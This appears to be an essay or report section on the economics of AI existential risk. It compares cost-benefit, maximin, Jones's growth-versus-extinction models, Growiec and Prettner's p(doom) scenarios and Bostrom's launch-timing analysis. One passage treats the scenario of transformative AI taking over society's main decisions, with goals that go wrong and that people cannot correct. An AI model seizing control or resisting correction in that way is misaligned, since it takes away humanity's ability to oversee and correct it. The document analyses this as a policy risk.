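The AI programme is much less likely than ordinary safety spending to save anyone, even when both save the same number of people on average. Ten thousand well-placed guard rails, each expected to save one life, will almost certainly save thousands of people. At its break-even point, the AI programme also saves 10,000 people on average, but it has a 33,999 in 34,000 chance of saving nobody. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equal, but someone who wants to be confident that public money does some good will prefer the rails, while someone who thinks that everyone dying at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths will prefer the AI programme.

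### Sunstein on maximin

Some people would set probabilities aside and use the *maximin* rule, which chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This differs from Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which compares expected results across a range of probabilities.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the amount the rule guarantees, and the alternatives could have outcomes that nobody could accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so applying his principle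 still requires a rough judgement of probability.

Sunstein goes through the standard objections to the rule. One is that it is trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, and real precautions cost much more. Another is that it implies infinite risk aversion. He rejects this objection when officials know nothing about the probabilities, but accepts a version of it when they have a range. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, the rule could make them pay any price to eliminate it. He also grants that regulators rarely know nothing about the odds.

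His most practical objection is that maximin can exhaust a society's budget. A society may face many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards whose probabilities it knows, some as high as 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first possible catastrophe and have nothing left for a disaster that will almost certainly happen.

Phillips-Robins adds that the rule often gives no guidance, because no policy removes the worst case entirely. Humanity could go extinct with or without the $100 billion programme, and the worst outcome with it is extinction after spending the money. An official who applied maximin literally would therefore not fund the programme.

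Sunstein would have officials decide whether to use the maximin rule by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both roughly without probabilities. In his earlier article, *Maximin*, he says that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation but can be attractive when officials can't assign probabilities or when the distribution may have a fat tail. For the safety programme, the worst case is far worse than anything else and the cost is $294 per person, so paying for it fits the spirit of his advice.

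His advice is less favourable to banning the technology. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up what he calls "miracles", such as extraordinary improvements in health, whose probability may be just as uncertain. An official who considers only the worst case would ignore these benefits.

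## Whether to develop or delay AI: when a ceiling is needed too

A government that overestimates the risk from AI may waste $100 billion on a safety programme. If it halts AI development for the same reason, it gives up the benefits of AI, which could include much faster growth and cures for common diseases. So assuming a high probability isn't a safe choice for an official deciding whether to develop AI.

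As with the county road, a floor above the risk cutoff is enough to justify stopping, but justifying development requires a ceiling below the cutoff. If the cutoff falls between the official's floor and ceiling, the bounds don't settle whether to develop. Both bounds should apply to the chance of extinction if development goes ahead with its accompanying safety work, so any reduction in risk from a safety programme strengthens the case for developing.

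A lot therefore depends on the cutoff, and published values run from about 0.001% to 97%.

### How long to run AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of his 2024 article, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that, each year it runs, makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and has a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*. People survive with probability e^(−*δT*), and if they do, their consumption is e^(*gT*) times today's level from then on. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, so the discount rate and population size do not affect the answer.

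One more year of AI raises consumption by *g*. It costs *δ* multiplied by *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should keep the AI running until the two are equal, which happens when

*v* = *g* / *δ*

A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, spread over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, makes a year of life worth $250,000. Jones puts US consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* starts at around 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, *g* / *δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

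With logarithmic utility, *v* rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows, so a rise of 4 requires consumption to grow e^4 times, or about 55 times. At 10% annual growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk of extinction is 67%. Society should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer.

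With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so society should stop developing AI after four and a half years. If the annual risk is above 1.67% (10% divided by 6), society should never start, whatever the coefficient, because the expected loss exceeds the gain from growth even in the first year.

Jones works through annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are "completely made up". The other rows in this table apply his formula to different risks:

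| Annual risk | Years of AI, coefficient 1 | Total extinction risk | Years of AI, coefficient 2 | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

An official who knows only that the annual risk is at least 0.5% can't tell whether to run AI for 140 years or not at all. If she also knew that the risk was at most 1.5%, she could justify starting, but she would need a point probability to know when to stop.

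With logarithmic utility, the total risk that society should accept rises towards 63% as AI's annual risk falls towards zero, because society keeps the AI running until people are unimaginably rich. I find this hard to accept as advice. With a coefficient of 2, the total never exceeds about 5.5%.

The risk threshold also depends on the value of a year of life. Jones's 2025 paper puts US consumption at $56,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption rather than 6. The highest annual risk at which society should start using AI then rises from 1.67% to 2.2%. Jones finds that society should shut AI down immediately at a 2% annual risk, but with the lower value of life, logarithmic utility would support using it for about five years despite a 10% chance of extinction.

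A second correction lowers the acceptable risk. The model compares AI with no growth, but the US economy would probably keep growing at around 2% without AI. AI then adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and with *v* back at 6, the highest acceptable annual risk is 1.3%. Together, the two corrections give 1.8%, close to the original figure.

### A one-time risk

In Jones's second model, all the danger comes when society launches the AI. Either everyone dies at once or the survivors enjoy faster growth for good. The risk cutoff is

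1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if people survive)

Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows at 10% or, in an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity, becomes infinite immediately. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate:

| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
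|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because Americans are already fairly close to the upper limit on well-being. Longer lives, by contrast, don't lose value as people get richer, and they are measured in the same units as the risk of death.

Looking at life expectancy alone shows where the last column comes from. If *m* is the annual death rate and *ρ* is the discount rate, a person can expect 1 / (*ρ* + *m*) discounted years of life. In Jones's example the discount rate is 1% (after an adjustment for births), so halving the death rate raises discounted life expectancy from 50 years to about 67. A 25% risk of immediate death lowers it back to 50. Longer lives alone would therefore justify a risk of up to 25%, and with a coefficient of 3 the extra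 growth adds only about one percentage point.

Giving more weight to the future lowers or raises the cutoff depending on whether AI extends lives. Without longer lives, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff in the infinite-consumption case from 7.1% to 3.1% at a coefficient of 2, since there is more future to lose. With longer lives, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. But Jones gets 91% by choosing a discount rate that almost exactly cancels the lower death rate, which makes a future with AI close to infinitely valuable. He also gives a simpler example with no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

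All these cutoffs treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree and that their cutoffs could be lower.

### Whether the assumptions matter more than the probability

In the latest AI Impacts survey, about a quarter of researchers gave a probability of 1% or less and about a quarter gave 25% or more. Jones's cutoffs range from 1.9% to 57%, excluding the case of infinite consumption. The two spreads are similar, so disagreements about risk aversion and medicine matter about as much as disagreements about the danger.

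Which matters more depends on the risk estimate one starts with. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should go ahead in every case in the table. Someone who accepts the survey median of 10% should stop if AI brings only growth and the coefficient is 2 or 3, but go ahead if AI also halves the death rate. That person would learn more from studying what AI is likely to do for medicine than from finding out whether the risk is 8% or 12%.

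The official's range for the probability was 0.01% to 10%. If AI would halve the death rate and the coefficient is 2, the cutoff is 29%. Her ceiling is well below that, so she should go ahead under any reasonable rule. If AI brings only growth, the cutoff is 4.9%, which is inside her range. Stopping would then lose about 4.9% of the welfare of a successful AI future if the probability is at the floor, and going ahead would lose about 5.1% if it is at the ceiling.

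In the choice about funding the safety programme, one mistake was about 200 times as bad as the other, so she hardly needed to know how likely each end of the range was. Here the two mistakes are almost equally bad, so the answer depends on how she spreads probability over the range. If she spreads it evenly, the mean is 5% and she should stop, by a narrow margin. If she gives equal probability to each tenfold step, the mean is 1.4% and she should go ahead.

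The risk aversion coefficient is itself uncertain. Lashkari infers it from studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. In Jones's framework,

income elasticity of the value of life = risk aversion coefficient + 1 / *v*

The studies he cites find that the value of life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. With *v* at about 6, the coefficient is roughly 0.3 to 0.8, lower than any value Jones uses. At those coefficients, 10% growth forever makes Jones's AI future infinitely valuable, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

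This is a good reason to distrust the model at such extremes. The studies compare incomes that people have today, so they can't show how people would value consumption 55 times higher. Jones himself finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility justifies almost any gamble for infinite consumption. But Lashkari's calculation shows that the VSL evidence doesn't by itself support the more cautious coefficients of 2 and 3.

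### The scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*

Growiec and Prettner split the danger into steps. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The chance that it then takes over society's main decisions is *p*₂, and the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is *p*₃. Even if its goals are good at first, there is a chance, *p*₄, that they go wrong later and people can't correct them. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

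*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four chances are 50%, the total is 19%. In an example from Growiec and Prettner, AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, with a 10% chance of failure at each of the last two steps. The total is similar, at 15%, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 65%, compared with 6% in the first case. Someone deciding whether to develop AI also needs to know this chance, which surveys about extinction don't measure.

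Growiec and Prettner compare 30% annual growth after an AI takeover with 1.75% growth without one, using a discount rate of 3% and their preferred risk aversion coefficient of 1.5. They find that society should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but their table confirms the higher figure.) If extinction is certain to come eventually, society should build the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps growing with consumption, society should never build it in their model.

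These results are far more cautious than Jones's, mostly because of how they scale well-being. They set it to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Working backwards from their tables, today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if an average person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. Being alive is then worth vastly more than people's actual choices suggest. The last column below shows the cutoffs if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper:

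| Risk aversion coefficient | Reported cutoff | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

If annual consumption is $40,000, valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption makes it worth about $17 million, nearly 70 times the figure that US practice implies. So a reader who accepts a $10 million VSL shouldn't use the 0.28% cutoff. With this correction, the paper's conclusion that society should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe no longer holds, although many experts' estimates of the risk are high enough to rule it out even with a cutoff of 8% or 16%.

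Growiec and Prettner also compare a takeover only with slow growth, although they expect AI that stays under human control to speed up growth somewhat. If controlled AI brought 5% growth, the corrected cutoff for allowing a takeover would fall from 16% to about 10%, because people would have less to gain from the takeover.

They also doubt that anything like a social planner will make the decision. It may be left to a few political leaders and company executives who seem unusually willing to take risks, or who feel that competition leaves them no choice. Such people might go ahead at probabilities that most of the public would reject.

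### Willingness to pay is not a budget

Growiec and Prettner also ask what society should pay if nobody can stop AI. With a coefficient of 1, they find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The share is

1 − e^(−*p* × (10.8 + *g* / *ρ*))

Here 10.8 is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and *g* / *ρ*, which reflects the value of future growth, is 30% divided by 3%, or 10. When *p* is 10%, the exponent is about −2.1.

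This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because people would make it while their consumption was growing at 30% a year. They would be back to today's standard of living in about seven years and 50 times richer than today after twenty. The figure is no reason to think people would give up 87.5% of their present incomes without that growth.

The claim that society should pay at least 10% of consumption even on Yann LeCun's low estimate also needs qualifying, because the calculation behind it assumes that an AI takeover has already happened. It then sets *p*₃ and *p*₄ at 1% each, for a combined risk of about 2%. But in the paper's illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%, which makes the overall risk 0.01%. With the paper's main growth and discount rates, removing that overall risk would justify paying about 0.14% of consumption a year. For the United States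 this is around $27 billion, which is still large compared with present spending on AI safety.

These figures are all for removing the risk entirely, so none of them is a budget. If the best available programme removes only a twentieth of a 10% risk, the formula gives a payment of at most 10% of consumption a year, rather than 87.5%. In Jones's 2025 model with matching units, the best budget at a 10% risk is 15.8% of GDP for ten years.

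### Going slowly in order to learn

AI can be adopted in some sectors before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) let each sector choose when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster would strike at a rate of 10% a year if it is. The chance that the technology is disastrous falls to 27% after ten years without a disaster, and to 12% after twenty.

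A sector should switch to the new technology when the yearly gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Suppose a sector produces $100 billion a year with the old technology and $120 billion with the new one, but after a disaster the new one would also do $180 billion of damage a year. A stuck sector would then lose a net $60 billion a year instead of producing $100 billion. With a 5% discount rate, and growth of 2% for the old technology and 3% for the new, getting stuck costs about $6.3 trillion. If half of all sectors would be stuck, this one should switch only once the chance that the technology is disastrous is below about 6%.

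If the new technology instead grows at 4%, its damage also grows faster, getting stuck costs $9.3 trillion, and the chance of getting stuck has to be below about 4%. So a more promising technology can justify slower adoption. This caution comes from the chance of getting stuck, not from risk aversion, since the planner in the model is indifferent to risk.

The decision still requires a ceiling on the chance of disaster, but each sector has its own, and a sector that exceeds its ceiling today may not later. Sectors where the technology could do the least damage should adopt it first. Companies that don't bear the full harm of a disaster will adopt it too quickly. If governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous ones until the chance of disaster is low enough.

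In their model, people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) questions this. If regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is usually better, especially when people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that, unless people are very worried to begin with, a pause makes sense only if they can learn more about the dangers during it.

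Neither argument applies directly to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Evidence about that danger has to come from tests, theory and smaller accidents. I think this favours using weaker systems fairly freely, so that we can see their failures, while holding back any system that might be able to kill everyone.

### When to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is far more willing to accept risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

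(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. He compares the launch to dangerous surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

His 97% and the 25% from Jones's example come from the same formula. If *m*₀ is the annual death rate before AI and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, the cutoff from longer lives alone is

1 − (*ρ* + *m*₁) / (*ρ* + *m*₀)

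| Life expectancy without AI | Life expectancy with AI | Discount rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (Jones) | 200 years | 1% | 25% |
| 40 years (Bostrom) | 1,400 years | 0% | 97% |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| 40 years | 60 years | 0% | 33% |
| 40 years | 60 years | 3% | 15% |

Assuming an ordinary discount rate cuts Bostrom's cutoff by more than half, and assuming more modest medical progress lowers it further. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them, so he tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before.

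The 97% doesn't settle what risk a government should accept. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote the result as support for acceleration, although the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". The reply is that concern for existing people can be one part of a fuller view. The statistician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

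Leaving out future generations makes a large difference. Bostrom cites his own earlier work showing that, if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Someone who is old or ill has particular reason to hurry, as Bostrom says, while a healthy young person has less to lose by waiting.

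Being below the cutoff doesn't mean that society should launch immediately. Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, but Bostrom makes it his main subject. Each year of delay costs an average person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. It is worth waiting only while safety work improves the odds of a successful launch by more than that. The next table uses a simple version of his model, with no discounting and an initial risk of 50%:

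| Share of the remaining risk that each year of safety work removes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |

The best delay is short if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough. It is less than ten years in most of Bostrom's cases. Discounting usually lengthens it, unless life after AI is launched would also be much better than life now.

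To choose how long to delay, an official needs point estimates of both the starting risk and the speed of safety progress. A ceiling on the risk would show only that launching is better than never launching. A floor might even mislead her, because a higher risk is a reason to wait only if safety work can reduce it.

Bostrom thinks the most useful time to pause is after developers have built a highly capable system but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, so he expects safety to improve quickly for some months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

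The pause would also allow testing. In one version of his model, the official starts by giving equal probability to seven possible values of the risk, which range from 1% to 99% and average 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Before counting any safety improvements, one passed test lowers her average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%. Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, she can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

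A badly designed pause could increase the danger. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast afterwards. An official who finds that the risk is above her cutoff still has to ask whether the proposed pause would reduce it.
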